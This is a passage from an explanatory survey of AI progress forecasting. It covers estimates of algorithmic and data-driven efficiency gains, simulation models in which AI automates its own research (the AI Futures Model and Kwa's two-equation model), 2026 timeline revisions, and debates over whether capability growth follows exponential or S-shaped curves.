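The estimated contribution of algorithms also depends on the performance target chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes this problem in an early image recognition estimate, which tracked the compute needed to match a 2012 system. Algorithms seem to contribute little when the target is easy enough for early methods to reach with a little more compute, and nearly everything when it is so hard that those methods might need almost unlimited compute.

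A more serious objection to the 3x figure is that the 2024 method assumes all developers have equally good software at any given date, which is plainly false. Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower, and calls the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Gains that appear only at large scale

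At about 3x a year, algorithms should have become about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. Ho and colleagues (2024) extrapolated this figure from their trend rather than observing it directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions that would explain it.

The researchers started with a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. They swapped its modern components for older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. At this small scale, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains together would give a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly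 overlap.

The gap widened when Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at several sizes. The LSTM needed 29 times the Transformer's compute to reach a lower loss. Extending the curves to the scale of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² operations, they estimate that the switch to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and text, which replaced an earlier rule that favoured larger models, cut it by another 3.7x, and everything else they counted adds a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, with Transformers and the Chinchilla rule making up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Reaching 22,000x would take another factor of 6.5, and better data may supply some of it.

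This is a problem for the accounting identity, which has separate terms for compute and algorithmic efficiency. If the advantage of a Transformer grows with the size of the training run, a developer can raise measured efficiency just by buying more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that the gains independent of scale are only about 9% a year. (It uses an older and larger total from the same research, but the scale-independent part is still about 2.6x.) With k at 0.168, a gain of 9% a year would add less than 0.02 units of capability, compared with the 0.30 that the identity attributes to better methods.

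Even the growth rate of efficiency depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because the models are always twice as efficient as those.

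*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute stays fixed, progress eventually stops, however good the algorithms become. But the paper also offers a more hopeful reading of the evidence. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because their employers were planning large runs, and with fixed compute they might look for methods that suit small ones.

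The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 352x figure depends on extrapolating a curve across five orders of magnitude. But the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two curves' exponents by 25% in either direction.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked for a similar effect in recent models by testing whether scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, had become more sensitive to training compute since 2022–23. The estimated changes were all positive, but none was statistically significant. This suggests that a constant k may be a tolerable approximation for recent years. It doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because the field had already switched to Transformers well before 2022.

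Ho thinks scale explains only part of the measured progress. He points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

### Data as a driver

The Chinchilla formula explicitly includes the quantity of text. If parameters and text grow at the same rate, a fivefold annual increase in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. The supply can't keep up for long because web text grows only roughly linearly, as *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes. Mixture-of-experts models make the shortage worse. Tramel (2026) writes in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* that the amount of text they need depends on all their parameters, including those that are idle at any moment.

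A developer that runs short of text can train on the same text repeatedly or have an AI model write more, which researchers call synthetic data. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) compared the two approaches on a small scale. Both of its models had eight billion parameters, a training budget of 40 billion tokens and only 10 billion tokens of original text. One was trained on that text four times, and the other was trained on it once, with machine-written reasoning added to each document. They improved similarly at first, but the model trained on repeated text then levelled off while the other kept improving, especially at mathematics.

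Synthetic data makes the contributions of data and compute harder to separate. DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so the saving looks like a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The quality of data may matter more than its quantity. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest text to the newest was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth a 3.7-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

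Applying that proportion to the rise in b would attribute roughly 48% of capability growth to compute, 34% to data and 18% to algorithms. These shares are very rough. Patel and Han's runs were tiny by current standards, and they suspect that large models benefit less from careful filtering because they have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also argue that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible at all, which a test on small models can't measure. The two gains also overlap. Changing both recipe and text improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the whole period, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12x and 3.7x gives 44x.

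The texts they tested were mostly different selections from the same crawl of the web, and a developer can gain only a limited amount by filtering a fixed stock of text. Training data can also lack examples of whole skills, a problem that Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls coverage. For example, the web has plenty of finished code but few records of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run.

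Developers now pay to fill such gaps. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and start-ups turn real software into reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks that an AI can attempt repeatedly, with each attempt scored. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so environments were of little use until AI models could succeed at least occasionally. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, therefore counts the recent success of reinforcement learning as substantially a breakthrough in data.

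Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve once it passes the level of the best human experts, because developers will have to create better examples instead of collecting them. But it also points out that data in many areas has already been approaching that level, so the effect is probably small if progress there hasn't slowed.

Most driver models count data under algorithms instead of giving it a separate term, mainly because researchers can't tell the two apart from the outside. If a new model needs half as much text to reach the same loss, the text may be better or the algorithm may learn more from it, and Ho and colleagues (2024) say that their method can't distinguish these cases. Leading developers also disclose little about what they train on. Millidge considers "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for whatever compute doesn't explain. Combining the two doesn't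 harm a forecast while algorithms and data improve at steady rates. But if developers run out of good text to select and synthetic data proves a poor substitute, a model that combines them will keep projecting gains from filtering that are no longer possible.

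## How do simulation models combine the drivers?

The accounting identity takes the growth of compute and of algorithmic efficiency as given. A simulation model also represents where some of that growth comes from. Researchers use computers to find better algorithms, which make AI more capable, and capable AI then does some of the research. The modeller writes an equation for each link, sets the starting values, and has a computer run the equations forward in small time steps.

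### From the brain to the economy

Most of these models descend from Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020). Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, allowed for better algorithms that would reduce that amount, and asked when a developer would have enough. Her median was 2050. Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) based its estimate on a scaling law instead of the brain. As a language model's loss approaches its minimum, a reader needs a longer passage to tell its text from a person's. The scaling law can therefore be used to estimate the compute at which a model could pass for human over the length of a scientific paper, for example. Neither method accounted for AI speeding up its own development. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) did so by splitting software and hardware research into many tasks and estimating how much more effective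 compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. With Davidson's settings, the model predicts that AI will be able to do almost anything people can in 2040. Epoch AI's GATE (2025) connected automation to the wider economy, where the returns from AI help pay for more chips. Its median settings give 2034.

All of these models need a figure for how much compute human-level AI requires, and nobody has a good way to measure it. The AI Futures Project thinks METR's results are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

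### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the group published in December 2025, starts with the time horizon an AI would need to be an "automated coder", meaning that a company with one would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, set this horizon at three years of human work with 80% success, while his colleague Eli Lifland set it at roughly 130 years.

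The model then plots METR's trend against effective compute instead of calendar time and extends it to the required horizon. This gives the effective compute that an automated coder needs, and the date it arrives depends on how fast effective compute grows.

During the first stage, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks. The tasks that people still have to do delay the rest, because finishing one task early is a poor substitute for finishing another. Coders working in parallel also get in each other's way, so doing twice the work takes about four times as many coders. The model combines this coding labour with the compute available for experiments. If the number of chips stays fixed, there is a limit to how much even unlimited coding labour can speed up research. The forecasters are very unsure of that limit, and their 90% interval for it runs from 2 times to 201 times.

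The second stage models research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as a median one. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so it helps only a little until its taste is better than that of most of the staff. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which has the taste of the best human and makes all human researchers obsolete.

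At every stage, the same equation turns research into better algorithms:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = taste × experiments / (algorithmic efficiency)^β

Here "experiments" is the combined output of coders and compute. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the research effort needed to keep improving them at the same rate.

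In the third stage, AI does all the research and has better taste than any human. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency improves the AI's taste by about 19% but makes further progress about 24% harder. With progress from taste alone, each doubling of research speed therefore takes about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, taste improves enough to outweigh the added difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the one before until the technology nears its limits. Compute also keeps growing, so AI can reach superintelligence even if the doublings don't speed up, but it takes longer.

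This last part of the model rests on very little evidence. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, points out that the formula implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median has ideas about 50 times as good as the median researcher's. He has no idea whether that is right, and no such researcher exists to test it against.

With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030. He moved his own median to 2032 because he expected the model to contain mistakes and because it assumes data will improve in proportion to algorithms. The model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

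### The shape of the horizon curve

The first stage is very sensitive to whether doublings of the time horizon get easier. Suppose AI needs 12 more doublings, enough to go from an hour to about two working years, and the next one takes five months. If all the doublings take equally long, AI gets there in five years. If each takes 10% less time than the last, AI gets there in three years, and if each takes 10% more, in nearly nine. Small changes in this parameter add up over many doublings, which is how the arrival date of the automated coder can move by two decades in METR's comparison. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2029 to 2034 when he made the doublings equally hard and changed nothing else. With equal doublings of about four months, the recent pace, it was 2030.

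The group's previous model had the same problem. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a detailed April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent. (The scenario's timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the authors started writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), so it wasn't simply the model's median run.) In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal objected that the forecasters had assumed the shape of the curve without good evidence.

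If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at an hour or a thousandth of a second. A forecast like this hardly depends on how capable AI is today. titotal also extended the curves back in time and found that they fitted METR's earlier results poorly.

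The forecasters later corrected several mistakes in the model but kept a curve that steepens. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which an exponential curve can't represent because its horizon is always finite. Lifland also points out that he never simply accepted the old model's results. One version predicted a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder, in December 2028, while his own median was 2030.

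Their argument is reasonable, but it only shows that the curve must steepen or jump at some point, and a forecaster needs to know when. Kokotajlo himself thought the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning was a more likely reason than steepening for the faster trend since 2024.

### Kwa's two equations

Kwa's response was to leave the time horizon out. He thinks it is too poorly defined for anyone to pin down how its doublings change. His model, which METR published in February 2026, has two equations:

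dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_hac))

S is algorithmic efficiency, and dS/dt is how fast it grows. L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much research increases with labour and compute, and β sets how quickly further improvement gets harder, as in the larger model. In the second equation, C × S is effective compute, and E_hac is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute, and σ is the S-shaped curve from earlier formulas, with natural logarithms.

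Dividing L by 1 − f represents people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. AI's own labour doesn't appear because Kwa assumes that AI finishes its tasks too quickly to ever delay the others.

This example of a time step uses α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7, β = 0.6 and v = 0.4, all within Kwa's ranges. At the start, AI does a third of the tasks and algorithmic efficiency is growing at 5x a year. L, C and S all equal 1, with the units of research chosen to match that growth. For AI to do a third of the tasks at this level of effective compute, E_hac must be 5.7. In Kwa's inputs, labour doubles and compute grows by 2.6x each year.

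| Quantity | Start | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour, L | 1 | 1.19 |
| Compute, C | 1 | 1.27 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, S | 1 | 1.50 |
| Effective compute, C × S | 1 | 1.90 |
| Share of tasks automated, f | 33% | 39% |
| Labour per remaining task, L / (1 − f) | 1.50 | 1.96 |
| Annual growth of S | 5x | 4.8x |

Three months of growth at 5x a year raises S to 1.50. The second equation then gives f = σ(0.4 × (log 1.90 − log 5.7)), or 39%. Each remaining task now has 31% more labour, which adds only 5% to research because α is 0.2. The extra compute adds 18%, and together they raise research by 25%. But better algorithms are harder to improve, which cuts the growth rate by 21% and slightly more than cancels the gain. If β were 0.4 instead of 0.6, growth would have risen to 5.5x a year.

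Automation contributes little in this step. Most of the extra labour came from hiring, and most of the extra research came from chips. Automation has a larger effect later, because going from 98% to 99% automation doubles the labour available for each remaining task. In this example, AI reaches 99% when effective compute is about 550,000 times its starting level. That would take just over five years at the initial pace, and longer in the full model because Kwa assumes that growth in both labour and compute slows from 2029.

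Kwa ran the model many times with parameters drawn from his ranges. His note gives the median date for 99% automation as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another. In most runs, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's, even though AI in the model never fully automates the work and has no superhuman taste.

The results depend most on β and v. With β at 0.9, the median moves to 2034. It moves past 2036 only if raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to 73% takes more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. The relative weight of labour and compute affects the results much less, because both are growing fast. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

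That is a strong claim for a model that took him about 15 hours to build and write up. Most of his assumptions are cautious, but one makes progress faster. He multiplies labour by compute, so unlimited compute would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. In the AI Futures Model, progress would reach a limit in that case. Kwa thinks the difference matters little because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. His dates are close to those of the larger model, but he based his model on it and took some of his inputs from it, so the agreement is weak confirmation. It does suggest that the dates don't depend on most of the larger model's 33 parameters.

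Kwa would like to run a hindcast on data from before 2026 but doubts it is feasible, because automation is the main effect in his model and AI automated very little research before 2025. Older data could still help test β, which applied even when people did all the research, but would be almost useless for testing v. Forecasters can't yet check the feedback that produces both models' most dramatic results, although they can fit the models to the present.

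### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project first moved its dates later because it rebuilt its model. With median settings, the *AI 2027* model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the horizon curve steepened, or in September 2028 if it didn't. The rebuilt December model forecast one in December 2031, three to five years later. The group attributes its change of mind more to better modelling than to new evidence.

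About two years of the five-year difference come from AI helping less with research in the new model before it can do all the coding. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithms would permanently improve twice as fast, however hard new ideas became to find. A bug in the old model also exaggerated the help from AI systems between today's and the superhuman coder. Another year comes from including compute for experiments, which the old model left out, and another from slower growth in compute and staff. New parameter estimates account for the rest.

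In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The table gives each forecaster's median date for an automated coder, after they adjusted the model's output using their own judgement. The published forecasts include Brendan Halstead's from August onward.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | | Mid-2030 |
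| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April change. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. New models had kept to the fast trend since 2024, but METR had also changed its tasks, which may explain part of the faster pace. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This judgement about what the horizon means brings the forecast date closer even if the trend stays the same.

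By August the forecasters had accepted much of Kwa's complaint. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that they don't know which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The other, which they give the most weight, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

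A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. The resulting forecast for an automated coder is May 2028.

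The target is clearer than with time horizons, but today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR believed was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in a survey. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, starting from 1.2x gives May 2029 and starting from 4x gives September 2027.

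Forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident, but the same people chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift parameters. The forecasters also differ in how uncertain they are. In August, Kokotajlo put the 90th percentile for an automated coder at April 2030, while Lifland put it at October 2070. The forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so their dates aren't strictly comparable with the newer ones.

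### A result the model had nearly ruled out

In November, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace led to the biggest revision of the year. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

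The forecasters responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x is slower than the growth in most of the runs they had kept. They also tried simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone substantially slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

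Filtering a model's runs to keep those that match the data makes sense if the equations are right and only the parameters are uncertain. When the data fall in a range the model gave less than a 4% chance, the equations themselves may be wrong, and filtering wouldn't fix them. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation in both the parameters and the structure of the model but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations therefore matter more, although several of them rely on Anthropic's own reports about its staff and its automation.

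Outsiders can't check the METR estimate very well either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the forecasters are right to shorten their timelines but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

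The economics blogger Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes a later step in the model, in which AI turns its skill at AI research into skill at everything else. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, which requires this step to happen soon after a superhuman AI researcher arrives. People with longer timelines often doubt that it will happen so quickly, because developers may first have to collect data from fields where success is harder to score. METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds.

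Tadepalli also thinks that extra compute for experiments probably caused some of Anthropic's acceleration. In a simulation model, automation speeds up research, which improves the AI and speeds up research further, whereas acceleration from extra chips continues only as long as the company can keep adding them.

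## Why can separate advances add up to a smooth curve?

Chips have limits, developers run short of good text, and each new training method yields smaller gains as they perfect it. Yet AI progress has looked fairly smooth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, show how several advances that each level off can together look like one exponential. They use the same idea to argue that AI progress may soon flatten.

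### A product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues assume that each advance follows an S-curve over time and that the advances multiply. Training a model to reason, for example, is worth more if the underlying model is already strong. In their theorem, capability at time x is

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

There are k advances, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, rising from 0 to 1. The advances reach their inflection points, where each adds the most per unit of time, at intervals of α. The theorem sets upper and lower limits on f for any α of at least 2. Until time 0, f grows exponentially at a rate close to k. It then grows more and more slowly until the last inflection point, after which it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

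As with effective compute, the growth rate of the product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. A single S-curve grows at a rate of 1 − σ, the share of its ceiling that it hasn't yet reached. The table applies this to three curves with inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12.

| Time | Growth of curve 1 | Growth of curve 2 | Growth of curve 3 | Growth of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
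| 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A growth rate of 1 means capability multiplies by about 2.7 in each unit of time. The rate is roughly the number of advances that haven't matured yet, so it can only fall. On a logarithmic axis, the product bends downwards throughout, although a short stretch looks straight.

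Progress from a fixed set of advances therefore always slows down eventually. The theorem can't be used to predict when, because it applies equally to advances that mature next year and in 2060. Anyone forecasting an early plateau has to estimate its date from data.

### When new advances keep arriving

Steady exponential growth requires new advances to replace the ones that mature. In the theorem, every curve grows exponentially from the start, even the last to mature. Real advances contribute nothing until someone invents them, so a more realistic factor starts at 1 and rises to some higher value.

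Suppose each advance eventually makes AI four times as capable and takes about 13 months to go from 10% to 90% of its effect. If a new advance reaches its midpoint every year, capability grows fourfold a year on average. The pace stays between 3.4x and 4.7x a year because each advance speeds up while the previous one slows down. With measurements as noisy as METR's, a forecaster would see a straight line on a logarithmic axis and no sign of the separate advances.

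If one advance never comes, growth falls to about 1.2x a year in the middle of the gap and recovers when the next one arrives. The curve is smooth only if advances arrive regularly, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

A smooth exponential curve also depends on the advances multiplying. If each one added a fixed amount, advances arriving at a regular pace would produce a straight line on a linear axis, and the percentage growth rate would keep falling. Ge and colleagues call the multiplicative assumption critical to their theory and say that validating it still needs a lot of work.

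### The single S-curve

Ge and colleagues made two forecasts from METR's time horizons. The simpler one fits a single S-curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released in November 2025). The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, so growth in minutes per month had already peaked when they wrote.

The ceiling of such a curve is twice its value at the inflection point. The leading models closest to that date were o3 in April and Grok 4 in July. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists their horizons as 94 and 109 minutes on the original tasks, which Ge and colleagues used. That implies a ceiling of roughly 190 to 220 minutes, not far above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes.

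Before the paper came out in February 2026, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 above that ceiling, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. This was weak evidence against the curve, because the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks that were one to four hours long, the range where most of the progress in 2025 happened. On the expanded suite, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes.

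Claude Opus 4.6 is a much bigger problem for the curve. Anthropic released it the same month as the paper, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling. That figure comes from the expanded suite, on which GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to at most about five and a half hours, still less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon.

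Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among wrongly identified S-curves (also called sigmoids), ahead of forecasts that solar power installation was about to level off. The post argues that everyone knows growth must end eventually, but forecasters keep assuming it ends when they do their analysis.

### Why the curve fitted so well

The S-curve matched past data very closely. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But measuring errors in minutes favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

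Measuring error in minutes also gives the early models little weight in the fit. With its inflection in June 2025 and a ceiling near 200 minutes, the curve rises so steeply that it puts the GPT-4 of March 2023 at under half a minute, while METR measured 5.4 minutes on the same tasks. In minutes, this error is no worse than predicting 99 for o3 instead of 94, but in proportion the curve is wrong by more than a factor of ten. The curve fits the last year and a half well, but not the years before.

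Another result in the paper suggests that the errors reflect the fitting method as much as the shape of growth. Ge and colleagues also tried a model made of two exponentials, one for base models and one for reasoning. This model could match METR's single exponential almost exactly if the contribution of reasoning were tiny, yet its mean squared error was more than eight times as large. The researchers had fitted it to the success or failure of individual runs, rather than to minimise errors in minutes.

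They acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair and note that they scored every curve on the data they used to fit it. Adding parameters usually improves such a score whether or not it improves the forecast, and an S-curve has one more parameter than an exponential.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a problem for both sides. To say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, a forecaster needs a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. Celsius works this way for temperature, but no measure of AI capability does. A trend plotted in minutes has a different shape from the same trend plotted in doublings. However, a ceiling on one of these scales is also a ceiling on the other, so Lewis's objection doesn't answer the evidence from Opus 4.6 against the single S-curve.

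### The two-curve version

The other forecast is closer to the theory. Ge and colleagues split the time horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" covers pretraining and any later training that doesn't involve reasoning, and "reasoning" covers training a model to think at length. Each follows an S-curve over model release dates. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

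This version has more room to grow than the single S-curve, and its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. The results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 therefore don't refute its plateau, but they suggest that its forecast was too low. METR's long-run trend, which doubles every 196 days, was also too low. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the expanded suite, it gives nearly seven hours for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

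Testing the plateau itself is harder. The same calculation gives a horizon of a little over ten hours for June 2026. Once reasoning reaches its inflection point, it can at most double the horizon, so the plateau would be around 20 hours, or higher if base models can still improve. METR's suite isn't reliable above 16 hours, and its newer tasks differ too much from the older ones for a forecaster to simply join the two series.

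If both S-curves were levelling off, progress on a logarithmic scale should have been slowing by mid-2026. METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up instead, on an index whose points correspond roughly to equal multiples of the time horizon. That is only one company's index, but the result conflicts with Ge and colleagues' model, which would need another driver to explain it, such as AI's own help with research.

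They would probably accept that. They write that forecasters can't tell from data alone whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. They also had only 14 months of reasoning models from which to estimate the inflection point for reasoning, and their estimate fell more than six months after their last data point.

The abstract of a later conference version, *Position*, still places the single curve's inflection point in the past. The full title, previously a question, now states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. The abstract also says the paper aims to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, rather than to make a rigorous forecast. This more modest claim holds up much better than the one in the title.

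### Seeing the bend in advance

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports the modest claim. It fits four shapes to METR's data on individual tasks: a straight line on a logarithmic scale, two curves that steepen, and an S-curve. They fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. On average, the straight line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and one of the steepening curves in November 2027, while the S-curve almost never reaches it. A METR researcher replied that some of these shapes would fit the older models poorly, but with those models added, the four shapes still scored about the same.

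An S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential early on, and scarce data is only part of the reason. The S-curve begins as an exponential, and it is only 10% below that exponential when it reaches 10% of its ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches half. If the horizon initially doubles every seven months, the curve takes 22 months to go from 10% of its ceiling to half, where the inflection point lies. To spot the slowdown almost two years before that point, a forecaster would have to notice a 10% shortfall, but METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on the expanded suite runs from about half the estimate to more than twice it. Kwa and colleagues reached much the same conclusion, that the early data can't show when a plateau will come.

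An S-curve has an extra parameter, its ceiling, which early data barely constrain. A slightly low result for one new model can bring the estimated ceiling down to just above today's best score, and a slightly high result can raise it far above that score. A forecaster who expects an early plateau needs a reason other than the fitted curve, such as a limit on chips or money.

### Does a replacement always turn up?

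People looking for reasons the trend might slow tend to examine its drivers one at a time. They find that good text is running out, or that chips can't shrink much further, and conclude that progress will slow. Those who trust the curve reply that such analyses have often correctly predicted that a driver would run out, but the trend continued because another driver, which nobody had foreseen, took over.

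Anyone can estimate when AI progress will run into a known obstacle, but the ways round it may be harder to foresee because nobody has invented them yet. The known drivers may also result from something more lasting, such as the money to be made from better AI, which keeps people looking for new methods. On this view, a list of drivers is always incomplete, and forecasts based on it are too pessimistic because it leaves out methods that are still to come.

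Critics answer that a stack of S-curves has flat stretches of no fixed length, because nothing ensures that the next invention will arrive just as the last one fades. World population looked exponential for centuries, but its growth rate peaked about 60 years ago, and no replacement driver appeared. A forecaster in 2009 who extended the growth of Spain's economy would also have been badly wrong. People can easily remember the trends that continued and forget the others, so the claim that extrapolation has a good record should be tested on a fair sample of trends.

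Whether AI progress paused during the "winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s seems to depend on what one measures. Funding and interest collapsed, and critics cite these periods as flat stretches, but the winters are hard to find in a graph of how well computers played chess.

Astral Codex Ten gives the airspeed record as an example of a series of advances that eventually stopped. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands because nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation. An engineer and an economist might have predicted that limit, but someone with only the list of past records couldn't have.

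For cases where nobody understands the process well enough, the blog recommends Lindy's Law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend is T years old, the chance that it continues for at least s more years is

T / (T + s)

If the AI trend began in 2019, it is seven years old and has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

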